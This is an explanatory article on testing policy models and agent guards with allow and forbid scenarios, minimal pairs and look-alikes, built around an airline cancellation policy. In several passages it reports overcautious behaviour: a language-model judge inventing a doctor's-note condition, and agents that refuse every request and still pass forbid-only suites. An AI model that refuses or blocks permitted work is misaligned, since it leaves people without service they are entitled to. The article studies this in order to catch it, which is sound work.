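# Testing policy models with scenarios of allowed and forbidden actions

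## What is being tested, and what a test consists of

In computing, a policy is a set of rules about who may do what and under which conditions, such as which staff may open a patient's record, which files a program may delete, or when an airline's service agent may cancel a booking. Software now applies many such rules, and sometimes it learns them from examples. Either way, the rules can be wrong. Policy testing means trying a policy on small, concrete cases whose right answers are already known. The idea comes from software engineering. *A Survey of Access Control Misconfiguration Detection Techniques* (Shen, 2023) explains that a policy tester sends requests to a policy and compares the responses with the expected ones, just as a software tester does with a program's inputs and outputs.

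### Policy models

The tests examine a *policy model*, which is anything that maps a situation and a proposed action to a *verdict*, or that chooses actions meant to obey such verdicts. The verdict is usually allow or forbid, but some policies need more values. For example, an airline might tell its service agents to hand a customer over to a human colleague whenever part of the trip has already been flown, which makes the handover required rather than just allowed. A verdict can also be undetermined, when the available facts do not settle the matter. *AgentPolicyForge* (2026) describes a guard (a component that checks an AI agent's proposed action before it is carried out) with five outputs: pass, monitor, verify, modify and block. Anyone testing that guard against allow and forbid verdicts first has to decide whether "verify" counts as allow or forbid.

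Policy models can be specified or learned. A person or program writes a *specified policy* from stated rules. Open Policy Agent's *Policy Testing*, a documentation page for a tool that runs access rules as code, contains a small example with two rules: anyone may create a new user, and a user may read their own profile. A *learned policy* comes from logs, labelled examples or rewards. The guard in *AgentPolicyForge* is learned. Its developers train it on cases generated for the purpose, and it judges each tool call (an agent's request to run a function, such as a bank transfer) from the user's request, the policy text and the system state visible before the call. Older learned policies are simpler. Shen describes how Bauer and colleagues mined if-then rules from access logs, assuming that most of the logged decisions were correct.

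Policy models also differ in whether they judge actions or choose them. The Open Policy Agent rules and the trained guard both judge actions that somebody else proposes. Other systems choose the action themselves, and these can be specified or learned. For example, *Towards Enforcing Company Policy Adherence in Agentic Workflows* (Zwerdling, Boaz and colleagues, 2025) points out that experts have long coded company rules by hand into customer-support software. A learned system might be a program that reinforcement learning has trained by trial and reward. In reinforcement learning, "policy" always means the kind that chooses, a mapping from situations to actions, which is narrower than its meaning here.

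A tester can give a system that judges actions any situation and any action and read its verdict, but with a system that chooses actions, the tester can only set up the situation and observe what the system does. *AgentTrustCI* (2026), a test framework for language-model agents, works in the second way. Each test case lists the tools an agent may and may not use, and a checker goes through the record of the agent's calls. The checker reports a failure at the first call that uses a tool outside the allowed list, uses a tool on the forbidden list, or has a missing, prohibited or out-of-range parameter.

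Some systems fit both categories. A language-model agent with a policy document in its instructions follows written rules, but how it follows them is learned. The tester examines this agent's behaviour, because the agent can ignore much of the document even when the document is correct.

### The airline policy

One small policy will serve as the running example. Its source is Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, who built a benchmark of simulated customer-service conversations, some of them at an airline. Their policy document lets the agent cancel any reservation within 24 hours of booking, or if the airline itself cancelled the flight. Outside those cases, business-class passengers can always cancel, and economy passengers can cancel only if they bought travel insurance and its condition is met. Zwerdling and colleagues quote a shortened version when they explain ToolGuard, their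 system for turning policy documents into guard code. Shortened further, it becomes this. An agent may cancel an economy booking only if the customer has confirmed the cancellation (C) and at least one of the following holds:

- H: at most 24 hours have passed since booking
- A: the airline has cancelled the flight
- I: insurance covers the cancellation

As a formula:

allow = C and (H or A or I)

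The simplification leaves out business class. It also leaves out partly flown trips, for which the original tells the agent to transfer the customer. It merges two facts about insurance (the customer bought it, and the reason for cancelling is health or weather) into one. It requires confirmation specifically for cancelling, whereas the document by Yao and colleagues requires it for any action that updates the booking database and does not list cancellation among its examples. The document also warns the agent that the booking system does not check the cancellation rules. This matters for testing because a cancellation that breaks the rules will go through if the agent requests it, unless some guard blocks it.

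Four yes-or-no facts make sixteen combinations, few enough to write out.

| H | A | I | Verdict if the customer confirmed | Verdict if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | forbid | forbid |
| yes | no | no | allow | forbid |
| no | yes | no | allow | forbid |
| no | no | yes | allow | forbid |
| yes | yes | no | allow | forbid |
| yes | no | yes | allow | forbid |
| no | yes | yes | allow | forbid |
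| yes | yes | yes | allow | forbid |

The policy allows seven combinations and forbids nine. Eight of the nine lack confirmation, and in the ninth the customer has confirmed but has no ground for cancelling.

### The parts of a test

A test consists of the facts of a situation, a proposed action, the expected verdict, and the clause that justifies the verdict. The facts and the action together form a *scenario*. Suppose a customer booked an economy seat 30 hours ago, the flight is running as planned, she has no insurance, and she has told the agent clearly that she wants to cancel. The proposed action is to cancel the booking. The expected verdict is forbid, so this is a *forbid test*, and the clause that justifies the verdict is the requirement that H, A or I hold. If the same customer had insurance and an illness that it covers, the expected verdict would be allow, by clause I, and the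 test would be an *allow test*.

Access-control research splits a scenario slightly differently. *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (2025) divides a request into four components: a principal (whoever makes the request), an action, a resource and the attributes of the environment. In the airline scenario, the service agent is the principal, the booking is the resource, and the number of hours since booking is one of the attributes.

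A test can run with only the facts, the action and the expected verdict. In the documentation for Open Policy Agent, one test supplies a request by the user "alice" to read the profile of "bob" and expects a denial. The reason appears only in the test's name, which mentions getting another user. The clause that justifies the verdict helps people when a test fails months later and they have to find out whether the policy or the test is wrong. Without it, they must reconstruct why anyone expected that verdict. The system by Zwerdling and colleagues stores the passages of the source document that support each rule, next to examples of requests that comply with it and requests that violate it.

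A test of this kind works like a unit test. A programmer who tests a sorting function calls it on a short list and compares the result with the correctly sorted list. *An automated model-based test oracle for access control systems* (Bertolino, Daoudagh and colleagues, 2018) similarly describes testing the component that makes access decisions by sending it requests and comparing its responses with the expected ones.

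Testing a policy differs from testing a sorting function in where the expected answer comes from. People agree on what a sorted list is without consulting any sorting function, but a policy is itself a statement of what is right. If the tester derives the expected verdict from the rule under test, the test will pass whatever the rule is. Shen notes that finding errors in a policy requires a second representation of what its owner wants, and gives the example of Crig, a tool that generates requests by comparing a policy with altered versions of itself. The requests are useful, but an administrator still has to check the responses by hand, because otherwise any error in the policy would become part of the expected answer. The source of the expected verdict is usually called an *oracle*, and Bertolino and colleagues identify the lack of one as the shared drawback of the request generators they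 reviewed.

An error in a policy also affects more than an error in an ordinary function, because other things are checked against the policy. In formal verification, a program comes with a machine-checked proof that it meets a specification. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) notes that when the specification is too weak, the verifier may certify an incorrect program. Similarly, a guard will enforce a mistaken rule every time. *ToolGuardian* (2026) describes a system of declarative rules for agents' tool calls. These rules always return the same verdict on the same facts, but the paper treats them as an executable specification and claims no proof that the policy is complete.

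### Default deny

The two Open Policy Agent rules only ever grant access. Nothing in them forbids alice to read bob's profile. She fails because no rule lets her in. This convention, that whatever no rule allows is forbidden, is called *default deny*. *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* states it exactly, for policies that contain deny rules as well. A policy P grants a request q if and only if

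(some rule in P returns Allow for q) and (no rule in P returns Deny for q).

So silence means forbid, and where an allow rule and a deny rule both match, the deny rule wins.

If a policy denies by default and has only allow rules, deleting a rule can turn an allow into a forbid but never the reverse, so only an allow test can detect a missing rule. The example on the Open Policy Agent page has two tests that expect access and two that expect denial. When the reader deletes the rule about creating users, the test for creating a user fails and the other three still pass. In the airline policy, deleting clause I changes only one of the sixteen verdicts, the one where the customer has confirmed and insurance is the only ground. None of the nine forbid tests is affected. Deleting a deny rule has the opposite effect, so only a forbid test can detect it.

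Not every system denies by default. The checker in *AgentTrustCI* rejects tools outside the allowed list only if that list is not empty. If the list is empty, the checker skips the comparison, and any tool not on the forbidden list passes this part of the check. A test author who leaves the list blank to mean "nothing allowed" therefore gets nearly the opposite result.

### Two ways to be wrong

A policy model *wrongly allows* an action when it allows one it ought to forbid (over-permission), and *wrongly forbids* an action when it forbids one it ought to allow (over-restriction). Let P be the set of situation-action pairs that the policy model allows, and W the set that it ought to allow. The wrongly allowed pairs are in P but not in W, the wrongly forbidden pairs are in W but not in P, and the policy is correct when P = W. For example, an airline agent that cancels a booking without the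 customer's confirmation has wrongly allowed a cancellation. If it refuses to cancel a booking for an insured customer who is ill, it has wrongly forbidden one.

Both errors go by many names. Shen's survey calls them the "security problem" and "accessibility problem" in one place and "under-constraint" and "over-constraint" in another. "Positive" and "negative" are also ambiguous as names for the tests. In *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026), a positive test input satisfies all the conditions for access. But people who evaluate a detector of violations usually count the violation as the positive case, which would make the forbid tests the positive ones.

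Wrongly denied access is easier to notice than wrongly granted access. Users complain when a policy wrongly blocks them from doing their work, and Shen reports that Bauer and colleagues turned to log mining because these users get frustrated and take up administrators' time. Nobody complains about having too much access, and the system behaves normally until someone exploits the gap. Shen gives the example of the American bank Capital One, which discovered a breach of more than 100 million people's data four months after the misconfiguration that led to it.

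When a system built on a language model wrongly forbids an action, the typical cause is that the model has invented a condition. *PolicyGuide* (2026) describes a model that decides when an agent may change a database. Its instructions are to apply all the prerequisites in the policy and no others, so that it does not withhold authorisation over something it merely inferred. In the airline case, a judge of this kind might refuse an insured customer because she has not sent a doctor's note, a requirement that sounds sensible but is not in the policy.

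### A warning about "soundness" and "completeness"

The literature on formal specifications describes the two errors in terms of soundness and completeness, but papers differ on which term goes with which error. Agarwal and colleagues call a specification sound if everything it accepts is acceptable according to the original intent, and complete if it accepts everything that is acceptable. *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* (Feng, Kurin and colleagues, 2026) defines soundness as accepting all the intended outputs, and completeness as rejecting all the unintended ones. Each usage is internally consistent, but a specification that accepts an unintended output is unsound under the first and incomplete under the second.

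| Fault in the specification | Agarwal and colleagues | Feng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts what it should reject (wrongly allows) | unsound | incomplete |
| Rejects what it should accept (wrongly forbids) | incomplete | unsound |

Both papers appeared in 2026 and concern specifications that language models write, so a reader could easily interpret one paper's figure for "soundness failures" using the other's definition and get its meaning backwards. It is safer to avoid both terms and say whether the policy allows forbidden actions or forbids allowed ones.

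### Why a suite needs both kinds of test

With one test for each combination, the airline example has 16 tests. A policy model that forbids everything passes all nine forbid tests and fails all seven allow tests. Its overall score of 56 per cent makes it look mediocre when it is useless, and on a suite of forbid tests alone it scores 100 per cent. A policy model that allows everything passes all seven allow tests and fails all nine forbid tests.

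People can accidentally install a policy that forbids everything. For example, if a system treats a crash as a refusal, a guard that crashes on every request forbids every action. Zwerdling and colleagues saw something close to this when language models wrote their guards. The code failed more often on examples of compliance than on examples of violation, which they attributed to invented code that kept a guard from running to completion, whatever the request.

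Careless wording can also lead to this problem. Feng and colleagues show a draft specification for a program that decides whether a list of numbers is a sorted list that has been rotated. The draft required only that the list have this property if the program answers "true", so a program that always answers "false" satisfies it. The corrected specification requires the answer "true" if and only if the list has the property. The airline policy has the same flaw. Read strictly, "An agent may cancel only if the conditions hold" doesn't say that the agent may cancel when they do hold, so an agent that never cancels anything complies. The equals sign in the formula adds that permission, and the seven allow tests check it.

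Leaving out the forbid tests distorts the result just as badly. Agarwal and colleagues had language models write formal specifications for programming problems. GPT-5.3-Codex got 77 per cent of the problems right when judged only on cases that a specification should accept, but 58 per cent when also judged on cases that a specification should reject. The drop was smaller for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strongest model in the study, which went from 82 to 78 per cent.

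Lopsided test suites for AI agents tend to contain only forbid tests, probably because people write tests about the things they fear. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives three sample tests, which require an agent to refuse harmful requests (such as one for instructions on making explosives), make no more than five tool calls, and read documents only from two approved websites. An agent that refuses every request passes all three, since it makes no calls and reads nothing. It would also pass the policy check in *AgentTrustCI* when that check is run by itself, because the check looks for faults only in the calls an agent made. A few allow tests would catch this agent in both cases. One such test could be a harmless research question that the agent can answer only by opening a page on one of the approved sites.

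## Writing scenarios from the text of a policy

The sixteen verdicts for the airline policy came from a formula, but most policies exist only as prose, so a tester has to work out the scenarios from the text. The best time to do this is before anyone writes the formula or trains the model, because then mistakes in either cannot carry over into the tests.

The practice has a long history in software engineering. *Inverting the Shield* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which applies it to chatbots, cites a 1996 framework by Phil Stocks and David Carrington for deriving tests from a specification of what a system should do. In behaviour-driven development, which Dan North proposed in the 2000s, a team describes software through short examples of the form "given this situation, when this happens, then that should follow". Gojko Adzic's book *Specification by Example* (2011) recommends that developers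 and customers agree on such examples and use them as the statement of requirements. A policy scenario fits the same form, as in "given an uninsured booking that is 30 hours old, when the agent proposes to cancel it, then the verdict is forbid".

### Splitting the text into rules

A single sentence often contains several rules. For example, Lu and colleagues split "Do not distribute drugs or firearms" into two prohibitions. If a tester treated it as one rule, a test about drugs would seem to cover it, and a policy model that left out firearms would pass. The airline document also combines two rules when it allows cancellation within 24 hours of booking "or if the airline cancelled the flight".

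A policy can also be split too finely. The next sentence in the document by Yao and colleagues, which contains the insurance requirement, begins with "Otherwise". Read without the sentence before it, it would forbid an uninsured passenger from cancelling two hours after booking, which the policy allows. Datla, Vurity and colleagues (2025) met this problem in *Executable Governance for AI*, where they used language models to turn documents such as the EU AI Act into machine-readable rules. They tried giving the model single sentences, sentences with their neighbours, and whole paragraphs. Single sentences led to incomplete rules when a clause depended on the surrounding text. Sentences given with their neighbours overlapped, which led the model to restate the same rules. Whole paragraphs worked best. Someone doing the job by hand can also read a paragraph at a time and write each rule out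 in full, so that no rule depends on an "otherwise".

It helps to number the rules. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a system that first rewrites a policy as a numbered set of atomic requirements, so that people can trace each formal rule back to the policy clause it came from. If each test is also labeled with the number of the rule it covers, anyone can see which rules have no test.

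Some rules will never have an objective pass-or-fail check. Datla and colleagues had a language model judge whether each rule has one. The model found one for 86 per cent of the rules from the American medical privacy regulation HIPAA, but for only 33 per cent of those from the articles of the EU AI Act. The tester should keep rules without such a check on the list and mark them as untested, because leaving them out would make the test suite look more thorough than it is.

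### Marking the parts of each rule

The tester then marks who acts, what they do, what they act on, which conditions and exceptions apply, and whether the rule allows, forbids or requires the action. Published systems record slightly different parts. *Prose2Policy (P2P)* (2026), which translates access rules into code, uses decision, subject, action, resource, condition and purpose. *Beyond Single-Policy* (2026), on company chatbots, records when a clause applies, which part of the response it governs and what effect it has, and keeps a short excerpt of the original text for later checking. Datla and colleagues have a separate field for exceptions, which makes testing easier because every exception needs its own tests.

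In the airline policy, the actor and the action are always the same (the agent cancels an economy booking), so only the conditions and effects differ.

| Rule | Condition | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The customer has not confirmed | forbid |
| 2 | The customer has confirmed, and at most 24 hours have passed since booking | allow |
| 3 | The customer has confirmed, and the airline has cancelled the flight | allow |
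| 4 | The customer has confirmed and bought insurance, and the insurance covers the reason for cancelling | allow |
| 5 | The customer has confirmed, but none of rules 2 to 4 applies | forbid |

Rule 5 comes from the word "only" in the original. Rule 4 separates the two insurance facts that the formula merged into one.

People agree more on whether a passage contains a rule than on the rule's parts. Datla and colleagues' annotators scored 0.83 for agreement on the presence of a rule and 0.63 on whom it applies to. The two statistics differ, but in both 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give. GPT-5-mini had a similar weakness. It extracted a rule from 93 per cent of the passages where the annotators had found one, but its conditions scored only 0.44 out of 1 for similarity to theirs, as judged by another language model. Recurring failures included omitted qualifiers, mishandled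 nested exceptions, and confusion between "may", "should" and "shall".

One restatement of the airline policy also leaves out a qualifier. *Prompting Policies for Multi-step Reasoning and Tool-Use in Black-box LLMs* (2026) contains instructions for an airline agent that turn the cancellation rules into yes-or-no questions. The insurance question includes the cabin class and whether the customer bought insurance, but not whether the insurance covers the reason for cancelling. An agent that followed it would cancel for an insured customer who had just changed her mind.

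### One scenario that complies and one that violates

Each rule needs at least one scenario in which the action follows it and one in which the action breaks it. Datla and colleagues generate both kinds for the rules they can check from a system's inputs and outputs. *Compass* (2026) does something similar on a larger scale, building 5,920 queries for eight industry settings from lists of what a company's chatbot may and may not do.

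Rules 2, 3 and 4 are alternative grounds for cancelling a booking. A booking that is 30 hours old fails the condition of rule 2, but the agent may still cancel it if the airline has cancelled the flight. A forbid test therefore has to rule out all three grounds. An allow test should satisfy exactly one. If the customer in a test for rule 3 booked an hour ago, the test will pass even if somebody has deleted rule 3, because rule 2 also allows the cancellation.

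For both reasons, a scenario should state every fact that any rule mentions, even facts that seem irrelevant to the rule under test. Many of these facts belong in the booking system and not in the customer's message, because the same cancellation request may call for approval or denial depending on the database (Abichandani, Chong and colleagues, 2026, *EDGEGEN*).

### Minimal pairs

The two scenarios for a rule are most informative when they form a *minimal pair*, meaning they differ in one fact and have opposite expected verdicts. Six scenarios are enough to give the airline policy a minimal pair for each of its five facts.

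| Test | Hours since booking | Flight | Insurance | Reason | Confirmed | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | running | no | illness | yes | forbid |
| 2 | 20 | running | no | illness | yes | allow |
| 3 | 30 | cancelled by airline | no | illness | yes | allow |
| 4 | 30 | running | yes | illness | yes | allow |
| 5 | 20 | running | no | illness | no | forbid |
| 6 | 30 | running | yes | change of plans | yes | forbid |

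Test 1 forms a separate pair with each of test 2 (time), test 3 (the flight) and test 4 (insurance). Tests 2 and 5 differ only in confirmation, and tests 4 and 6 differ only in the reason. The agent with the incomplete insurance question would pass test 4 but fail test 6.

A minimal pair is especially useful for testing learned policies, because they can reach the right verdict for a bad reason. If the customer is rude in every forbid test and polite in every allow test, a model that reacts only to rudeness will get a perfect score. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, describe real cases of this problem in language research. In one collection of sentence pairs, where the task is to say whether one sentence follows from the other, the words "sleeping", "tv" and "cat" almost never appear in pairs where the answer is yes.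 A model can exploit this pattern without understanding either sentence. The two scenarios in a minimal pair have the same tone and vocabulary, so a model can't use these to tell them apart.

Gardner and colleagues took ten existing test collections and had experts make small edits to individual items, usually so that the right answer changed. Models did markedly worse on the edited items than on the originals, by up to 25 per cent. For many of the collections, editing roughly 1,000 items took only about a person-week. They advise against consulting a model while writing the edits, because this skews the tests towards that model's weaknesses.

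They also count a model as consistent on a set of related items only if it gets every item right. For minimal pairs, this is much stricter than counting single tests. A policy model that allows everything gets one scenario right in every pair, so it passes half the tests and none of the pairs. One that decides at random passes, on average, half the tests and a quarter of the pairs.

Passing every pair doesn't prove that a policy is right. Gardner and colleagues say that their edited sets have only "negative predictive power", as they can reveal a wrong boundary but cannot confirm a correct one. The airline tests have the same limit. A policy could require confirmation for rules 2 and 3 but omit it for rule 4, so that the agent may cancel an ill, insured customer's booking without asking her. This policy would pass all six tests. A seventh test, with the facts of test 4 but no confirmation,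 would expose the error, but the tester could not tell from the table that this test is missing.

### Look-alikes

A look-alike contains a detail that seems to matter but doesn't, whereas a minimal pair changes a fact that does. The detail makes a forbidden action look allowed or an allowed one look forbidden. *XSTest* (2023), a well-known collection of look-alikes for chatbots, has 250 harmless questions of ten types that an overcautious model might refuse, such as how to kill (stop) a Python process. It also has 200 questions that a model should refuse, made with small edits to the harmless ones, such as changing the Python process to a person.

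Facts that a policy makes irrelevant are good material for look-alikes, as are neighbouring rules that a reader could confuse with the one under test. Under the airline's policy, for example, the cancellation rules apply regardless of membership status. Another rule offers some customers a certificate if they complain about a delayed flight and want to change or cancel the reservation, and a reader could easily take this to mean that a delay is a ground for cancelling. In each of these examples the customer has confirmed.

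| Scenario | Looks | Verdict | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| A gold member without insurance booked 30 hours ago | allowed | forbid | Membership makes no difference |
| The flight is six hours late, and the customer booked last week without insurance | allowed | forbid | A delayed flight is not a cancelled one |
| A customer booked a basic economy seat five hours ago and has changed her mind | forbidden | allow | The 24-hour rule asks for no reason and covers every fare |
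| An uninsured customer has changed his plans, and the airline has cancelled the flight | forbidden | allow | One ground is enough |

The basic economy scenario looks forbidden because of another neighbouring rule. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (2026) quotes the rule from the airline policy: "Basic economy flights cannot be modified." This rule covers changes to a booking, not cancellation. However, the same policy lets passengers change cabin on any reservation, including basic economy, without changing the flights. A tester who writes a scenario about a basic economy passenger asking for a better cabin will notice that the two sentences seem to conflict, and somebody has to decide whether the request is allowed before the scenario can serve as a test.

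### Having a language model write the tests

Writing scenarios by hand is tedious. In *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases*, Cunha and Macedo (2025) measured how well a language model can do it instead. They gave GPT-5 one-sentence requirements, such as "Only students can be enrolled in courses", and asked for equal numbers of allow tests and forbid tests in Alloy, a formal language that describes everything through sets and relations. Each test describes a complete situation. For the course requirement, it lists every person, every course and who is enrolled in what, and the expected verdict is whether the requirement permits that situation. The tests resemble those for the airline, except that no one proposes an action.

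The 43 requirements came from four small models of a course system, a photo-sharing network, a production line and a train station. Cunha and Macedo use these models as exercises for students, so they had two things that testers rarely have: a correct formal version of every requirement and thousands of different wrong versions that students had submitted. They could check the tests against the correct versions and count how many of the wrong ones the tests would catch.

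In their first experiment, they requested three allow tests and three forbid tests per requirement, 258 in total, and varied the number of example tests in the prompt. A test counted as valid if it ran, respected the earlier requirements of the same model and had the right verdict.

| Example tests in the prompt | Valid tests | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Five | 247 | 96% |
| One | 205 | 79% |
| None | 118 | 46% |

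Most of the difference was due to syntax. Even without examples, 86 per cent of the tests with correct syntax were valid. Cunha and Macedo suspect that GPT-5's training data contained few Alloy tests, because most teaching material on Alloy doesn't use them. The longest prompt was the cheapest to run ($3.56 against $4.20 without examples), since GPT-5 reasoned less. Two repeat runs gave nearly the same success rate. With the five-example prompt, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 81 per cent and the smaller GPT-5 Mini 67 per cent. All three models date from 2025, and newer ones would probably make fewer syntax errors.

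Misreadings may be harder to get rid of. Over the three runs, GPT-5 wrote 14 tests with the wrong verdict, 13 of them forbid tests. Nine came from one requirement, "A professor cannot teach colleagues". GPT-5 took "colleagues" to mean all other professors, but in the correct version it means professors who teach a course together. Many students made the same mistake, and this requirement had 312 different wrong versions, more than any other in the course model. Another three came from the rule that users of the photo network "can see ads posted by everyone". GPT-5 wrote forbid tests in which a user did not see some ad, as if "can" meant "must". The equivalent mistake with the airline policy would be to fail an agent for not cancelling a booking that it was allowed but not required to cancel.

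Cunha and Macedo then ran test suites of different sizes against the students' wrong versions.

| Tests per requirement | Wrong versions missed, on average |
|---|---|
| 1 allow, 1 forbid | 38.10% |
| 2 allow, 2 forbid | 17.02% |
| 3 allow, 3 forbid | 9.90% |
| 4 allow, 4 forbid | 7.45% |
| 5 allow, 5 forbid | 6.43% |

The gains shrink quickly as suites grow, and even the largest suites caught every wrong version for only five requirements. An exhaustive search showed that two well-chosen allow tests and two well-chosen forbid tests would usually have caught them all. So the choice of scenarios matters more than their number, although Cunha and Macedo concede that nobody could reliably find the ideal four without seeing the wrong versions.

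The figures make the results look somewhat better than they are, because they cover only requirements for which every generated test was valid (35 of the 43 in the largest suites). Cunha and Macedo needed the correct versions to identify these requirements. A tester without a correct version would have to check each verdict by hand or accept some invalid tests, which can make a correct policy look wrong.

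One of their examples shows how a sensible-looking pair of tests can miss a mistake. In the course model, a person can be a student, a professor, both or neither. For "Only students can be enrolled in courses", GPT-5 wrote an allow test in which the only enrolled person is a student, and a forbid test in which a professor who is not a student is enrolled in two courses. The most common wrong version that students wrote, "no professor is enrolled", passes both tests. But it wrongly forbids enrolling someone who is both a professor and a student, and wrongly allows enrolling someone who is neither.

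The two tests are not a minimal pair. Among other differences, the enrolled person is a student in the allow test but a professor and not a student in the forbid test, so either change could explain the verdict. A minimal pair would take the student from the allow test and remove only the student status. The expected verdict is then forbid, but the rule "no professor is enrolled" would allow the enrollment because the person is not a professor either. A look-alike in which a professor who is also a student is enrolled in a course would catch the opposite error, where the rule forbids an enrollment that should be allowed.

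### Generating violations from a policy

Lu and colleagues fully automate the process of turning policy text into tests with a system called POLARIS. They use the usage policies of AI companies and several Chinese regulations. A language model splits each clause into atomic prohibitions and translates them into logical formulas, each stating that a certain kind of actor violates a particular rule by doing a certain thing to a certain kind of object. POLARIS then joins the actors, objects and actions from all the formulas into a graph, merges near-synonyms and has a language model add plausible links. Random paths through the graph may combine several rules, and a language model turns each path into a query. For example, a path from the rule "Do not compromise the privacy of others" through a link between privacy and medical records produces a request for help with reading a neighbour's records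 without consent.

POLARIS produced at least one query for every rule in all 13 policy sources, which Lu and colleagues report as 100 per cent clause coverage. Existing collections of harmful requests cover a smaller share of the rules. MaliciousInstruct, for example, covers only 46 per cent of those in OpenAI's policy. But a query written for a rule may not test it. In one of the paper's own examples, the rule prohibits extracting content from Mistral AI's products by unapproved methods, and the query is about counterfeit currency. By the paper's own measure, 92.9 per cent of the queries kept to the policy, compared with 88.9 per cent when a language model was given the policy text without the logical formulas. The formulas therefore improved this figure only modestly. Their larger benefit may be that each query comes with a record of the rule behind it.

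Lu and colleagues report 92 per cent accuracy for the translation into logic, ranging from 78 to 100 per cent between sources. A language model judged the accuracy, and it could miss a misreading that it shares with the model that did the translating. POLARIS also discards malformed or contradictory formulas, but this doesn't catch every formula that has lost an exception, because such a formula can still be consistent. In a narrower check, human experts identified the actors and objects in 50 clauses, and the system's answers matched theirs exactly 84.7 per cent of the time.

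POLARIS generates only violations, so it cannot show that a system forbids too much. This matters most for rules with exceptions. One rule in the collection prohibits inferring people's emotions at work or in education, except when necessary for medical or safety reasons. POLARIS turns this into a query about exploiting students' anxiety to manipulate them, which a chatbot should refuse. To test the exception, someone would have to add a scenario that should be allowed, such as one in which a school doctor needs help recognising signs of acute distress in a pupil under her care.

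## Deciding the expected verdict

A test is reliable only if its expected verdict is correct, so the verdict has to come from somewhere other than the policy being tested. Suppose a developer types a limit of 42 hours instead of 24, and a tester saves the policy's answer for an uninsured booking that is 30 hours old as the expected verdict. The test will pass while the typo remains and fail once somebody corrects it. Saved answers can show that a policy has changed, but not that it was wrong to begin with.

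Software testers call the difficulty of finding an independent source of verdicts the *oracle problem*. In 1982, the computer scientist Elaine Weyuker described the extreme case of "non-testable" programs, whose output nobody can in practice check for correctness. Policies are seldom that difficult to test because a person can usually work out the verdict for one booking, though getting hundreds of verdicts right is harder.

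Mistakes in the expected verdicts also blur comparisons. Suppose a share e of the verdicts in a suite is wrong, and a policy model gives the truly correct answer in a share a of the cases. If its errors are unrelated to those in the suite and the only verdicts are allow and forbid, its expected score is

a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

If one in ten expected verdicts is wrong, a perfect policy model scores 90 per cent and one that is right 80 per cent of the time scores 74, so a gap of 20 points shrinks to 16. The distortion is worse if a model's errors match those in the expected verdicts. A model trained on the same faulty answers could score 100 per cent and beat the perfect one.

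### Asking people

The policy's owner (at the airline, perhaps the head of customer service) has the most authority, because the owner can decide what an unclear rule means and everyone else has to guess. But owners have little time, and anyone who writes an answer key alone will make mistakes. *MetroLLM-Bench* (2026), which tests language models as ticket kiosks, contains a mistake in a scenario that appears in all six of its transit systems. The expected fare was for two adults, although the same test case required the fare for one.

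A second annotator from outside the project found the error by checking a sample of 50 cases. The annotator saw the network map and the fare rules next to each expected answer and could always choose "cannot verify". This option is worth copying, because a rater without it has to guess, and the guess looks like a considered verdict. The annotator confirmed 38 of 38 routes, 36 of 38 fares and 49 of 50 outcomes. Of the three objections, one was about the wrong fare and the other two were about questions in the benchmark's design.

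Checking every record takes more work. For *ATBench* (2026), five members of the project read all 1,000 records of agents' behaviour and changed only five of the verdicts (safe or unsafe). The labels may have been good, or the reviewers may have been swayed by them, since they started from an existing label and asked whether the record supported it, and people tend to accept an answer they have already seen. The check is stronger when raters write down their own verdicts before seeing anyone else's, and the owner then only has to look at the cases where they disagree.

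### Writing the policy down twice

A second specification, written separately, can supply verdicts for many scenarios at once. In *Testing Access Control Policies against Intended Access Rights*, Bertolino, Daoudagh and colleagues (2016) built TXPAINT, a tool that helps people compare a coded policy with an independent statement of who should have access. In their example, a service at the University of Nottingham, a short table of intended rights gives access to students of Spanish, German, Italian or French and denies it to everyone else, including the placement coordinator. The coded policy is in XACML, a standard language for access rules.

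TXPAINT generated 127 requests from the coded policy, too many to compare with the table by hand. It then selected 31 that expose 48 per cent of the deliberately planted faults, the same share as the full set. The researchers ran these 31 and examined only the nine that the policy permitted. Five of the nine looked wrong. In one, a student was taking both French and German, and in the other four, somebody was both a language student and the placement coordinator.

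The student with two languages could be evidence that either the coded policy or the table is wrong. Read strictly, the table covers only students registered for a single course, so the policy is too permissive. But Bertolino and colleagues point out that the university may have meant *at least* one course, in which case the policy is correct and the table needs revising. When two specifications conflict, something is wrong, and the owner has to decide what. Agreement is weaker evidence of correctness than it seems, since the 31 requests missed more than half of the planted faults. The researchers also looked only at permitted requests, so they could not have found anyone whom the policy wrongly forbids.

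The same group's 2018 model-based oracle avoids the manual comparison. It converts the coded policy into a graph and derives the expected verdict for each request from that graph. This works well for testing the software that evaluates policies, but it can't expose a mistake in the policy itself because the graph contains the same mistake.

A second specification can also be crude. Shen describes Bazz, a tool that compares a table of users' access rights with a table of the groups they belong to, assuming that members of the same group should have the same rights. Bazz would flag an accountant who can open files that no other accountant can. Administrators need to know the organisation well to set up the tables, and they have to sort out false alarms. Any second specification helps only if its errors differ from those in the first, which is doubtful when one person or one language model has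 written both.

### Letting a program or a language model decide

A program that computes the expected verdict takes very little effort to run once written, but its errors are typically coding mistakes that recur in every case they affect. In *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark*, Xiao and Cai (2026) audited nine public benchmarks in which AI systems apply written rules to cases, and found several such mistakes. In the tax part of a benchmark called RuleArena, the form requires subtracting one line from another and entering zero if the result is negative. The program that computed the expected answers did not replace negative results with zero. In one case this turned a tax bill of $703 into a refund of $387, so a model that followed the form failed. Correcting this step changed 27 of the 300 expected answers.

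A program can also get the right answer from wrong rules. In a tax case from another benchmark, DeonticBench, a woman may claim one $2,000 exemption for herself and one for her father. The reference program counted the father twice and left her out, but its total of $4,000 was still correct. The same rules would give a taxpayer without dependants no exemption.

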